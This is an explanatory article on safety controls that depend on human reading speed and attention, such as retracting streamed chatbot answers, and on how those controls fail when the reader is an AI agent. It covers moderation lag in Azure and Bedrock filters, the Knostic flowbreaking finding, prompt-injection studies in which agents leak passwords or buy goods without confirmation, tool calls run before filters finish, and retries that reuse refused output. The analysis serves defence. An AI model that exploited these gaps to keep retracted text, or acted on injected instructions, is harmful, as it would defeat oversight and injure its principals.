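# Safety controls that rely on human speed and attention, and how they fare when the user is an AI agent

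## What does it mean for a safety control to depend on human perception?

A human-calibrated control is a safety control whose effect depends on a limit of human speed, attention or eyesight. One example is deleting a chatbot's answer from the screen. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's chatbot, "Who is the leader of China?" Qwen's server sent a full answer naming Xi Jinping. The web page ended up showing only an error message, but a program that recorded the network traffic kept the answer.

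Many everyday protections rest on similar assumptions about the person at the screen. Websites use picture puzzles, limit the number of requests, show warnings before risky pages and publish terms of use. More generally, Iqbal (2026) writes in *What It Is, Not What It Says* that the web's security model "counts on a human behind each action". Browsers allow a pop-up only after the user has clicked or typed something, require permission before a site may use the camera, and display the site's address at the top of the window. When software does the browsing, a click no longer shows that a person intended the action, and perhaps nobody is looking at the address.

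Increasingly, that software is an AI agent: a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as browsing, running code or paying. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, describe the agent's work as a loop. The model receives an observation of the current state and selects an action, the surrounding software carries the action out, and the result goes into the next observation. Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, write the loop as a formula. Slightly simplified, the agent picks its action $a_t$ at step $t$ according to a policy

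$$\pi(a_t \mid i, o_t, h_t)$$

where $i$ is the principal's task in ordinary words, $o_t$ is what the agent receives from the page at that moment, and $h_t$ is the record of its earlier actions and observations. A website can influence the decision only through these observations. A warning that never enters them has no effect on what the agent does, while a sentence that no human eye could find may have a large one.

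### What an agent receives from a page

Google's developer guide *Build agent-friendly websites*, on web.dev, lists three main ways for an agent to view a site: screenshots, raw HTML and the accessibility tree. A screenshot shows the page as the browser draws it and comes closest to what a person sees. An agent that works from screenshots has to scroll to find a button further down the page. Kang and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use agents of Claude and Gemini in this group.

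Other agents work from the page's code. The browser turns a page's HTML into a tree of elements, the document object model (DOM), which scripts can then alter. Browser Use, an open-source agent framework, reads pages mainly in this form. Browsers also derive a shorter version, the accessibility tree, for screen readers and similar aids. It keeps each element's role and name but drops most of the layout. In the *Snapshots* documentation for Playwright, a widely used browser-automation tool, a tick box in a to-do list becomes a single line with the reference "e10", and the agent ticks the box by naming that reference.

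A program can also skip the rendered page and read the raw HTTP response, the data the server sends before any script runs. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* works similarly. It retrieves a page's text for Claude models and does not support pages that JavaScript builds in the browser.

A small invented checkout page shows how far these views can diverge.

| Element of the page | Screenshot | DOM | Accessibility tree | Raw HTTP response |
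|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price that a script fills in after loading | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only the script |
| "No refunds" notice inside an image with no text description | Yes | Only the image's address | An unnamed image | Only the image's address |
| Delivery terms in a collapsed panel | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden form field that adds gift wrapping | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Buy" button at the foot of a long page | After scrolling | Yes | Yes | Yes |

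A shopper sees the refund notice but may never open the delivery terms, while an agent that reads the DOM has the delivery terms from the start but does not get the refund notice. A hidden field orders the gift wrapping. As Iqbal points out, such a field is missing from the accessibility tree, but the browser still submits it with the rest of the form. The shopper and an agent that reads the accessibility tree would therefore both order wrapping without any sign of it.

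Kang and colleagues built pages with deliberate gaps of this kind to tell agents apart. On one page, a button appears only when the mouse pointer rests on the surrounding panel, so an agent that presses it without moving the pointer there must have found it in the code. On another, the labels of a quiz's answer buttons differ between the code and the screen, so the agent's choice indicates which it used. *TimeWarp* (2026), a test suite for web agents, shows the same Wikipedia home page side by side as HTML, an accessibility tree and a screenshot.

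Developers often provide an agent with several views of a page. Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, for example, offers both the page's structure and screenshots. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) gives two reasons for combining views: the raw DOM of a modern page buries its content in nested containers and styling code, and accessibility trees have gaps because many sites do not fully follow the accessibility guidelines. This makes controls harder to design, because a site's operator usually cannot tell which views a visiting agent has, and an agent with several may receive both what a person sees and much that a person does not.

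### The human limits that controls use

The control in the Qwen example relies on the limits of human reading speed. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute and fiction at 260. A separate experiment, *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate*, measured 252. At 238 words a minute, a person reads about four words a second. If a service displays a hundred words and removes them after two seconds, the person has read about eight, while a program connected to the stream has received all hundred.

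Length alone hides things from people because reading takes time. Anthropic gives the size of an average web page as 10 kilobytes, which is roughly 1,700 words of English, or seven minutes' reading. An agent can receive all of it as one input.

Reaction time limits how fast a person can respond to anything. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean reaction time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after correction for delays in the monitor and mouse. Age added only about half a millisecond a year. The participants knew what was coming and had one button to press, so anyone who has to read a dialog box and make a choice will need far longer. If a completed form comes back 100 milliseconds after the page appeared, no person typed it. A slower response doesn't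 show that a person did, though, because a programmer can add a pause.

Attention fades with repetition. Someone who sees the same dialog box twenty times a day learns to dismiss it without reading it, which psychologists call habituation. A language model does not tire in this sense, but the record $h_t$ may contain its nineteen earlier clicks, and there is no guarantee that the model will treat the twentieth box the same way as the first.

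Some safety controls depend on people being unable to see something, such as text in the same colour as its background. Others depend on people recognising something better than software can, as they long did with distorted letters.

Some controls also rely on the time a task takes a person. At one minute each, a person needs almost 17 hours to open a thousand new accounts. Software can open them in parallel, which replaces those hours with a computing bill that is not always small. Lù and colleagues estimated that a 20-step task could cost about $40 if an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read a DOM of a million tokens at every step (tokens are the word fragments that models process and vendors charge for). But the estimate depends heavily on the channel through which the agent reads the page. At the same price per token, reading a page would cost half a cent, based on Anthropic's figure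 for an average page.

Human limits can help a safety control or undermine it. People's slowness helps an operator ration access or retract text. Warnings and written disclosures work only if readers pay attention, so inattention already weakened them before AI agents were in use.

### Display, data and action

A control on the display changes only what appears on the screen. A control on the data determines what leaves the server, and a control on the action determines whether a click, login or payment takes effect.

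Ablove and colleagues found display and data controls in the same product. When Qwen's filter flagged the question, the server rejected the request and sent no answer. When the filter flagged the answer, most of the text had usually already reached the user's computer. Baidu's chatbot sent the whole answer, but the page sometimes displayed only a word or two.

Users can find it hard to tell from the screen which kind of control they have encountered. Fortune (2025) described how the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek typed out an account of the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, then replaced it with a stock apology. DeepSeek also blocks some questions outright, which leaves the user with a refusal too. Ablove and colleagues had to examine the traffic to tell the two apart.

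Password prompts often do control the action itself, but Lù and colleagues warn that an agent can get around them, and around two-factor authentication, if it holds a highly privileged key and calls a site's internal programming interface directly. The prompt protects the account only if the server demands the password on every route to the account.

Iqbal built a system, INTACT, that applies the control to the agent's actions instead of the page's text. For example, the software around the model refuses a click on a heading that is outside any link or button, regardless of how the heading is worded. Iqbal planted attacks on 1,091 real web pages. With a conventional design, 73.1% of them got through the agent's planning stage, compared with 12.8% with INTACT. The remaining attacks could get no further than a request for the user's consent. This is a large improvement, but the last barrier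 is again a person who has to read a dialog box and think about it.

### The replacement test

To test whether a control depends on a person, one can identify the human limit it relies on, imagine replacing the person with a program that has the same account and connection, and ask what would still prevent the harm.

Deleting an answer as it streams relies on the limits of human reading speed. A program copies the stream as it arrives, so the deletion gives no protection against it. A daily transfer cap that a bank enforces on its own servers doesn't rely on any human limit, and it stops a program at the same sum as a person.

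Camera permission is harder to classify. It relies on a person who reads the request and knows whether a video call is about to start. If an agent can press "Allow", the protection depends on the agent's judgement. If the browser prevents the agent from answering the request, a person still decides, but may have made that decision long before the agent acts. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent installed as a browser extension inherits permissions that its user granted earlier. If the user had allowed a meeting site to use the camera for one call, malicious text on a web page could lead the agent to join a different call with the camera on.

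The test assumes a program that receives everything sent over the connection, but a particular agent may receive less. In the Qwen study, Ablove and colleagues also ran programs that collected answers from the rendered page. These missed text that appeared and then vanished, so the team recorded the traffic too. An agent that works from occasional screenshots can miss the same kind of text, so deletion may well work against it until its developer connects it to the stream.

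### Honest principals, attackers and third parties

Whether a control fails also depends on whom the agent serves. When the principal is honest and wants, say, a flight to Boston, the risks are that the agent overlooks a condition its principal would have noticed or that the website turns away a legitimate customer. Lù and colleagues note that sites have trouble distinguishing malicious automation from agents that help a person. They expect that enforcing robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a site automated visitors should avoid, would penalise agents used as assistive aids along with bulk crawlers.

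An attacker can also be the agent's principal. In that case, an agent that reports every warning to its principal protects nobody, because the principal gave the harmful instruction.

In the remaining case, the principal is honest but a third party misleads the agent, usually through prompt injection, which is text that the agent reads and wrongly treats as instructions. Shapira and colleagues gave four agents, including Operator and Browser Use, harmless tasks on pages where an attacker had left a comment or an advertisement. The nine kinds of attack they tested, which included stealing passwords and impersonating the user, succeeded 80 to 100% of the time. The attacker only needed to be able to post on a public website.

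The usefulness of asking for confirmation before each payment depends on the situation. An honest principal can use the request to catch a wrong order, but an attacker will just confirm. If an agent has been misled, the request may be a person's only chance to notice the fraud, provided that the agent stops for it. Iqbal recounts a test in which researchers told Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation.

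A cap on requests per hour slows an attacker who wants to copy an entire catalogue but barely affects an agent reading ten pages for an honest principal. It would not have helped the buyer of the watch, who lost the money on a single order.

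## What happens when text is taken back after it has been sent?

Retraction removes text from the display after it has been sent. Chatbots need it because they stream answers, sending each piece while the model is still writing the rest. A service that waited for the complete answer could check it before sending it and would not need retraction.

### How an answer reaches the screen

A language model writes one token at a time. When an application asks for a streamed answer, the server sends each token, or a small group of tokens, as soon as the model produces it. Many services use server-sent events, a format in which the server keeps one HTTP response open and sends short messages through it, each beginning with "data:". Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a guide to the output filter in its Azure OpenAI service, includes a recorded stream. The user asks "What is color?", and the first three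 messages with text contain "Color", "is" and "a". A later message gives the reason the model stopped, and a closing line ends the stream.

The receiving application adds the new text in each message to what it already has. A chat page then redraws the answer with the extra word, which produces the typing effect. An agent's software can assemble the text the same way without displaying it.

HTTP has no command for recalling data that has arrived. To retract an answer, the server has to send another message, and the application has to respond by deleting its copy. The chatbot's own web page will do that, but other software receiving the same stream will do it only if a developer has programmed it to.

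### Why providers check text after sending it

Many output filters judge complete answers. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes how a service using such a filter must either send text immediately and leak harmful passages before it can withdraw them, or hold back the whole answer and keep the user waiting.

Users dislike waiting for a full response. Pratik (2025), in *Real‑Time AI Streaming with Azure OpenAI and SignalR*, writes that it "feels slow and breaks engagement". Journey of the Geek's *The Challenge of Logging Azure OpenAI Stream Completions* (2023) mentions unnamed studies in which users lost attention after delays of more than ten seconds. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes ten seconds to write 1,000 tokens, or nearly 700 words.

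*SentGuard* (2026), a paper about a filter that works sentence by sentence, gives formulas for the delay. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the answer, $M$ the number of sentences, $v$ the model's speed in tokens per second and $D$ the time that one check takes. Writing the answer takes $N/v$ seconds. With a single check at the end, the total time is

$$T_{\text{post}} = \frac{N}{v} + D$$

If the model pauses after every sentence until the filter has finished, the total is

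$$T_{\text{block}} = \frac{N}{v} + MD$$

The model can also write the next sentence while the filter checks the previous one. Then

$$T_{\text{async}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\Delta + D, \qquad \Delta = \max\left(0,\; D - \frac{N/M}{v}\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the time by which a check overruns the writing of the next sentence. The average answer in the *SentGuard* tests had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check took 36 milliseconds. At 100 tokens a second, the three totals come to 1.64, 2.18 and 1.64 seconds.

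The first and last totals are equal, but the user would wait much longer for the first text with one check at the end. Nothing appears for 1.64 seconds in that case, while overlapping checks let the first sentence appear after about 0.14 seconds, of which 0.1 is spent writing it. For a 1,000-token answer with sentences of the same length, the wait would grow to ten seconds with one final check but stay at 0.14 seconds with overlapping checks.

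A quick filter that needs only a sentence causes little delay for the user. The delay grows if the filter is slow or needs more text. At 400 characters per second, a service that collects 1,000 characters before each check would hold back the first words for 2.5 seconds, and the rest would arrive in bursts.

Developers complained about this on Azure. 陆 (2023), in *problem with streaming chat api*, asked on Microsoft's forum why Azure's stream arrived in lines when OpenAI's own did not. Another developer blamed the content filter and suggested applying to have it disabled. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a troubleshooting page for a software toolkit, relays users' suggestion to switch the filter to asynchronous mode instead, so that it runs alongside the stream without delaying it.

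### Azure's two modes

Azure's filter checks for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of each as safe, low, medium or high. Optional detectors can also detect other content, such as known song lyrics. The customer chooses the severity at which the filter blocks text, and whether it checks streamed answers in default or asynchronous mode.

In default mode, the service buffers part of the answer and runs the filter on it. If that part passes, the application receives it as one chunk. If it fails, the application receives an error instead, and the stream ends. Under the replacement test from the previous section, swapping the person for a program clearly makes no difference, because neither receives any of a blocked chunk.

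In asynchronous mode, the application receives each token immediately, and the filter's results follow in separate messages that contain no new text. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream and sends a signal, which Microsoft guarantees will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. The moderation lag is the amount of text delivered between the violation and the signal.

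Each verdict comes with three positions, counted in characters from the beginning of the prompt. The verdict covers the text from `start_offset` to `end_offset`. The filter has fully finished with the text up to `check_offset`, which never moves backwards. Suppose an answer has reached character 900 and a "safe" verdict arrives with a `start_offset` of 50, an `end_offset` of 600 and a `check_offset` of 450. The filter has finished with everything up to character 450. It has passed the next 150 characters for now but may return to them, and it has not yet given a verdict on the last 300, which the application already has.

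In Microsoft's other recorded stream, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the model begins to supply them. The service then reports no hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm in characters 65 to 1,056. Its next message flags the same range as protected text, and the stream stops. Because the service issues verdicts only on text it has already sent, the application has received all 991 characters by then.

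In the stream about colour, the filter's last verdict comes after the message that marks the model's output as finished. An agent therefore has to wait for the stream to close before it starts work, rather than starting as soon as it sees that message.

The service never deletes anything from the application. Microsoft recommends that customers write their own redaction code, which uses the positions to find and remove the offending text. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a newer version of the guide, tells customers to choose default mode if "your application cannot handle retroactive content removal". It suggests asynchronous mode for creative writing assistants and internal development tools. Suggesting it for internal development tools is awkward, because a coding agent is often one of these, and removing text from what an agent has read is harder than removing it from a page.

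Asynchronous mode has become easier to get. In *Announcing new AI Safety & Responsible AI features in Azure OpenAI Service*, Zarfati (2023) said it would soon enter public preview. Microsoft at first offered it only to customers it had approved to modify their filters. The company opened it to all Azure OpenAI customers in 2024, according to Microsoft's *What's new in Azure OpenAI Service*, and it is now a standard option.

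An application also needs to check whether the filter ran. According to *Content filtering*, if the filter is down or too slow, Azure completes the request without it and includes an error field in the response. A program that ignores this field will treat the text as if it had been filtered.

### Amazon Bedrock's version

Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from several developers, offers a similar choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes two modes. Synchronous mode, the default, buffers one or more chunks and scans them before sending them. Asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately, scans them in the background, and blocks later chunks once the scan finds a problem. Customers choose the mode with the `streamProcessingMode` setting, which is listed in AWS's *GuardrailStreamConfiguration*.

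| | Azure default | Azure asynchronous | Bedrock synchronous | Bedrock asynchronous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When text leaves the server | After a check | At once | After a check | At once |
| Stated limit on the moderation lag | Not needed | About 1,000 characters | Not needed | None |
| What the service does at a violation | Withholds the chunk and sends an error | Stops the stream and sends a late signal | Applies the policy before sending the chunk | Blocks later chunks |
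| Who removes text already delivered | Not needed | The customer's application | Not needed | The customer's application |

Bedrock can also mask sensitive information, for example by replacing a phone number with a label. AWS does not support masking in asynchronous mode, where the application may already have the number by the time the scan finds it.

Checks can be both frequent and timely. Bedrock also has a feature for building agents, and AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* lists its default interval between checks as 50 characters. At 100 tokens a second and four characters a token, the model writes that much in an eighth of a second. A longer interval means fewer checks but larger chunks.

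### How much a person reads, and how much a program keeps

At 100 tokens a second and four characters a token, text arrives at 400 characters a second, so it takes 2.5 seconds to reach Azure's limit of 1,000 characters. If the signal comes then, a person who reads 240 words a minute has read about 10 words, while a program already has the whole passage of roughly 170 words. The person would need more than 40 seconds to read that much.

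The share that a person reads before the signal does not depend on the length of the lag. If $r$ is reading speed in words per second, $w$ the number of characters in a word with its space, $c$ the number of characters in a token and $v$ the model's speed, the share is

$$\frac{r\,w}{c\,v} = \frac{4 \times 6}{4 \times 100} = 6\%$$

A shorter lag reduces the amount of text that leaks, but a person still reads 6% of that text. The share a person reads falls as the model gets faster. At 6 tokens a second, a person can read everything as it arrives, so retraction hides nothing. At 200 tokens a second, a person reads 3%. Faster models have therefore made retraction work better against human readers, but not against programs.

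These figures assume the person is looking at the offending passage when it appears. Someone reading a long answer from the top will be far behind the stream. If the violation begins 4,000 characters in, the stream reaches it after ten seconds, when the person has read about 40 words, and the text may vanish long before they get to it. But a password or phone number is short enough to take in at a glance, so retraction does little to protect it from anyone.

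The 1,000 characters are also an upper limit, and a filter may respond much sooner. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this timing on 813 unsafe responses, recording whether a filter first reacts by a marked point in the response, after it, or never.

### Knostic's findings and what has changed since

In November 2024, the security company Knostic published Evron's *LLM Flowbreaking*, which describes how ChatGPT and the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes began to answer a sensitive question, stopped after a few lines and replaced the text with an error message or a milder answer. The deleted answer was still in the HTTP stream, where the browser's developer tools displayed it.

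The other finding was that ChatGPT retracted an answer when the testers let it run, but left the text on the screen if they pressed the Stop button partway through. Evron's explanation is that the button halted the filter along with the model. This fault matters for human readers too, because they can read the text at their own pace if it never disappears.

Knostic sells access controls for language models, and Evron recommends such controls, along with holding answers back until they are complete. Evron could not see either company's internal design and calls the explanation for the retractions a "best guess". The tests would be hard to repeat because the prompts stopped working within hours or weeks, and the write-up lists the ChatGPT model as o1-mini in one place and 4o-mini in another.

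Other observers have confirmed the first finding. Ablove and colleagues recorded the same behaviour in Qwen's traffic, and the programmer Simon Willison had watched Claude 2 delete a nearly finished podcast transcript because its hosts had started talking about bomb threats. Willison's post, also titled *LLM Flowbreaking* (2024), doubts that Knostic had found a new class of attack, since anyone who displays text should expect people to copy it, and calls retraction "more safety theatre than a serious mechanism". Schneier's *Race Condition Attacks against LLMs* (2024) stresses that the weakness is in the code around the model, not in the model itself. The only evidence for the Stop finding is Knostic's own demonstration.

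When a user appears to be breaking its policies, OpenAI may now delay streaming the answer while it runs further checks, according to its *Safety checks*. If the answer fails, the user receives none of it. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes similar checks in ChatGPT, in its coding agent Codex and in the API that developers' programs use to call its models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that some of the newer filters can also interrupt a model while it writes.

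These controls act on the data, but they cover only some requests. OpenAI warns that, for organisations whose data it does not retain, an error about suspicious cyber activity may arrive partway through a stream. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, part of the documentation for a library of safety checks that developers can add to their own applications, recommends complete answers as the safe default. It warns that with streaming, offending content "may briefly appear". Even if that content is soon removed from a screen, an agent that saves what it receives still has it.

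Neither *Safety checks* nor the page on biological and cybersecurity requests mentions the Stop button, so it is unclear whether pressing it still ends the check. This is also unclear for Microsoft 365 Copilot, because Azure's documentation describes a service for developers.

Retraction is still in use. In the 2026 forum thread *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?*, users of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its Gemini models, reported that whole answers vanished after appearing. They wrote that the model used to stop at the violation and leave the text before it in place. One user reported losing an answer about a child eating ice cream with his mother in a café. A Google employee replied that they had not seen the change and asked for a recording.

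In *Content may violate usage*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a ChatGPT user describes taking quick screenshots of harmless work emails before they disappear. Another user had been recording the screen and could quote the lost text from the video. A determined person can keep retracted text without an agent, but an agent's software can save every answer automatically, including those nobody was trying to keep.

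### Where retracted text remains

Suppose a company's agent asks a model to summarise a personnel file, and the answer includes an employee's home address. The filter runs asynchronously and flags the address 600 characters later. On a chat page, the answer would disappear.

The agent's software adds the address to the text it is assembling from the stream. If the software does not delete the address there, it becomes part of the history $h_t$ from the previous section and enters the context window, the text that the model receives at each step. Agent software commonly resends that history with every call, so the model may receive the address dozens of times during one task.

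Deleting the text gets harder as the task goes on. When the history grows too long, many agents have a model condense the older part into a summary. The summary might mention that the employee lives near the Leeds office, which a search for the original address would not find. Some agents also save notes to a long-term memory that they consult in later sessions. If the address is in those notes, clearing the current conversation does not remove it.

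Logs hold further copies of the withdrawn text, because developers record what a model sent so that they can trace errors. Journey of the Geek reports that Microsoft advises against logging streamed text at its API gateway, a checkpoint through which a company can route its requests. A company that wants a record may have to make one inside each application, where a central deletion rule may not apply. An investigator may need the logs to establish what the agent received, so restricting who can read them may be better than erasing them.

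The agent may also have passed the summary to a second agent, such as one that writes letters. Azure sends its signal only to the application that opened the stream, so the first agent's software would have to forward it, and the second agent's software would have to track which of its drafts used the address. To make retraction work across a system, developers would have to label each piece of text with its origin and keep the label through every copy and summary. Even then, deleting the text would not recall a letter that the second agent had already posted.

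A stopped stream can also leave an agent with only part of an answer. If a model lists five conditions for a refund and the filter cuts it off after the third, the text may look complete. Microsoft tells developers to check the field that gives the reason the stream stopped. An agent whose software skips that check could tell its principal that there are only three conditions. Default mode carries the same risk because it can also stop an answer partway through.

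### Has this happened?

There are no public reports of an AI agent using retracted text. Knostic's tests involved people using a browser, and Ablove and colleagues used a recording tool that did not act on what it captured. The concern rests on the mechanism, and there is good evidence for each part of it. Retracted text stays in the stream, in asynchronous mode Azure and Bedrock deliver text before checking it, and agents carry earlier answers forward.

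An agent that works unattended has little reason to stream, because nobody is waiting for the first word. Its software can request the complete answer instead, and Azure then returns no content if the answer fails the filter, except for rare partial results with long responses. Text is more likely to be taken back after an agent has received it in products where a person watches the agent work, such as coding assistants, and in applications whose developers switched to asynchronous filtering to fix a slow stream.

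The lack of reported incidents is only weak reassurance. A user who sees a chatbot delete an answer may complain on a forum, as the AI Studio users did. But if an agent keeps an answer that its software should have deleted, nothing changes on the screen, and the company would probably find out only by comparing the filter's signals with the agent's history.

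## Can harmful output be stopped before an agent acts on it?

Agent software can prevent a harmful action by waiting for safety checks to finish before acting, but some software starts early to save time. If a filter flags output a second late, a person reading a chatbot's answer has read about four extra words, while an agent may already have sent an email.

### Tool calls that start early

An agent acts through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model, such as a request to send a message to a particular address, that the surrounding software carries out. One answer can contain ordinary text followed by two tool calls.

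Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, passes on each block of a model's answer as soon as that block is finished. In Anthropic's example, an answer with one block of text and one tool call reaches the developer's program as two messages. The reason the model stopped arrives later. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the `stop_reason` field is empty when a stream begins, and only the `message_delta` event fills it in. A program that runs each tool call on arrival therefore acts before it can check whether a filter has stopped the answer.

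Suppose a model is writing a 500-token answer at 100 tokens a second. At token 200, two seconds in, it completes a tool call that sends an email. If sending takes half a second, the email has gone by 2.5 seconds, but a filter only stops the model at token 300, 3 seconds in.

The time saved by starting early is often small. Let $N$ be the number of tokens in the answer, $n$ the token at which the tool call is complete, $v$ the model's speed, $\tau$ the time the tool takes and $D$ the time for one check of the finished answer. Waiting for the whole answer and the check adds

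$$\min\left(\tau,\; \frac{N-n}{v}\right) + D$$

to the step, because an early start only helps while the model is still writing. With the 36-millisecond check from the *SentGuard* tests, the delay in the email example would be 0.54 seconds. If the tool call comes at the end of the answer, $n$ equals $N$ and only the 36 milliseconds remain. That is probably the usual case for coding agents: Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, report that fewer than 10% of turns contain two or more tool calls.

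Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, appears to sometimes run a tool before the response has finished streaming. When a stream fails midway, Claude Code requests the answer again without streaming. Anthropic lets users turn off this retry because, with some proxies or gateways, it can cause a tool to run twice. That can happen only if the tool already ran once from the stream that the software then treated as failed.

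Checks on the principal's request can come too late as well. OpenAI's Agents SDK runs these checks alongside the model by default, and OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools when a check triggers. Developers can make the model wait for the checks by setting `runInParallel` to false. Checks on the output don't solve the problem, because they examine only the last agent's final answer, after the tools have run.

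A stream can also break off in the middle of a tool call. Suppose the call would delete `/projects/archive/2019`, but the connection drops after `/projects/archive`. Most software would reject the unfinished call, but software that tries to repair broken data might delete the whole archive. In the Agent SDK, a completed block normally ends with a `content_block_stop` event. Anthropic tells developers to treat a tool call's input as incomplete if the message ends while its block is still open.

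### A refusal that arrives as a success

Anthropic's API has a stop signal meant for programs. Since Claude 4, when a classifier detects a violation while the model is writing, the stream ends with `stop_reason: "refusal"`. Another field, `stop_details`, gives the policy category, such as "cyber", and a short explanation.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* stresses that a streaming refusal is a response, not an error. It has HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, and still contains the text the model had already written. The developer's program has to discard that text, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The program also has to reset the context by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the refusal, or by clearing the whole conversation. Otherwise, the refusals continue.

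Suppose a drug company's agent summarises 10,000 research papers overnight, and its software checks only for errors. A classifier stops 30 of the summaries partway through. All 30 responses have status 200, so the software files the fragments as finished summaries and the error rate stays at zero. Submitting the papers as a batch would not help, because Anthropic's batch service lists a refused request as "succeeded". If the agent instead works through the papers in one long conversation, the first refusal stays in its history, and later requests are likely to fail too. When a response is refused mid-stream, Anthropic still charges for the input and the output already streamed.

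One of the sample programs in *Stop reasons and fallback* runs a tool if the stop reason is `tool_use` and returns anything else as the final response, so it would mistakenly return a refusal that way too. More importantly, though, it requests the complete answer and runs a tool only after it has seen `tool_use`, so it never acts on a tool call from a refused answer. Requiring `tool_use` is safer than checking for a refusal. If the connection drops, the `message_delta` event that carries the stop reason may never arrive, so the absence of a refusal doesn't show that the answer passed.

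Even software that checks for refusals can miss some. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for running agents on its own servers, the stop reason for a refused turn can be `end_turn`, the value for a normal ending, so developers also have to check `stop_details`. When the model itself declines a request, without a classifier intervening, the refusal is returned as ordinary text.

Resetting the context after a refusal can cause an agent to repeat actions. Anthropic's sample code for handling refusals clears the entire conversation. This is harmless for a chatbot, but an agent that has just sent an invoice loses its record of doing so and may send another. Developers can avoid this by keeping a list of completed actions outside the conversation.

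Some retries also reuse the partial output. A developer can send a refused request to a different Claude model, which often answers it. AWS describes two ways to do this for Claude models on Bedrock. The developer can repeat the request exactly, or add the partial output so that the second model continues from where the first stopped. The second method passes on text that *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard, including anything harmful that the classifier correctly flagged.

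### Filters that judge unfinished text

A filter that recognises harm sooner leaves less text to clean up. But ordinary classifiers work poorly on unfinished answers because they were trained on complete ones. *From Judgment to Interference* (June 2025) tested a classifier built on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. When the classifier judged each answer again after every token, it stopped 37% of the harmless answers.

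Their alternative, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual words. The researchers built FineHarm to train it, a dataset of about 29,000 prompt-response pairs, of which about 12,800 have harmful responses. A language model marked the harmful sentences, and the researchers then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. They acknowledge that this method is crude, because harm often depends on more than word choice. The monitor also learns to classify complete responses, which helps it predict whether an unfinished one will be harmful. In use, it scores each token as the model writes it and stops the answer once it has counted $k$ harmful tokens. The researchers chose $k$ between 1 and 10. A higher value causes fewer false alarms but misses more harmful answers.

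They compared the monitor with classifiers of the same size on the tenth of the dataset they had kept out of training. The scores are macro F1, which combines false alarms and misses into a single number out of 100.

| Model size | Classifier, complete answers | Same classifier, unfinished answers | Streaming Content Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 95.7 | 88.8 | 95.6 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | 98.2 | 87.8 | 97.9 |
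| 7 billion parameters | 92.8 | 78.6 | 97.5 |

At the two smaller sizes, the monitor did nearly as well as the classifier that reads complete answers. At 7 billion parameters the monitor did better, perhaps partly because the classifier of that size was weak, performing worse than the one with 1.5 billion. The largest monitor missed 2.8% of harmful answers and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones.

On average, the monitor had seen 18% of a harmful answer's tokens when it stopped it. For an answer of 500 tokens,

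$$0.18 \times 500 = 90$$

tokens escape, or about 60 words. Not all of these words are harmful, because the count starts at the beginning of the answer. But they leave plenty of room for a password or a short tool call.

The stopping point also varied widely around the average. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful answers within the first 10% of tokens (50 tokens in this example) and over 80% within the first 30% (150 tokens). For the rest, more than 150 tokens got through. In the worst case, the monitor reacts only at the end of the answer.

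StreamGuard, the filter that *Predict, Don't React* introduced in April 2026, tries to predict harm before it appears. An answer that begins "To get into your neighbour's email account, first" contains nothing harmful yet, but most of its likely continuations do. To teach a filter this, the researchers took an unfinished answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, had other models complete it $R$ times, and had an existing safety classifier $J$ score each completed version between 0 and 1. The average

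$$s = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} J(x,\, y + c_r)$$

where $c_r$ is the $r$-th continuation, is the score that StreamGuard learns to predict. In the main experiments $R$ was 16, with four continuations from each of four models. If 12 of them turn out fully harmful and four harmless, the unfinished answer gets a score of 0.75. StreamGuard does not need to write any continuations in use, since it has learned to estimate the average directly.

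The training prompts and responses came from four public safety datasets, including WildGuard and BeaverTails. The main baseline was Qwen3Guard-Stream, an Alibaba filter that looks for the point where an answer has already become unsafe. Both filters had 8 billion parameters, and the test used the 813 unsafe responses mentioned in the previous section.

| | StreamGuard | Qwen3Guard-Stream (strict) |
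|---|---|---|
| Reacted by the end of the marked unsafe sentence | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| Reacted later | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Never reacted | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| False alarms on harmless answers that look risky | 4.5% | 4.6% |

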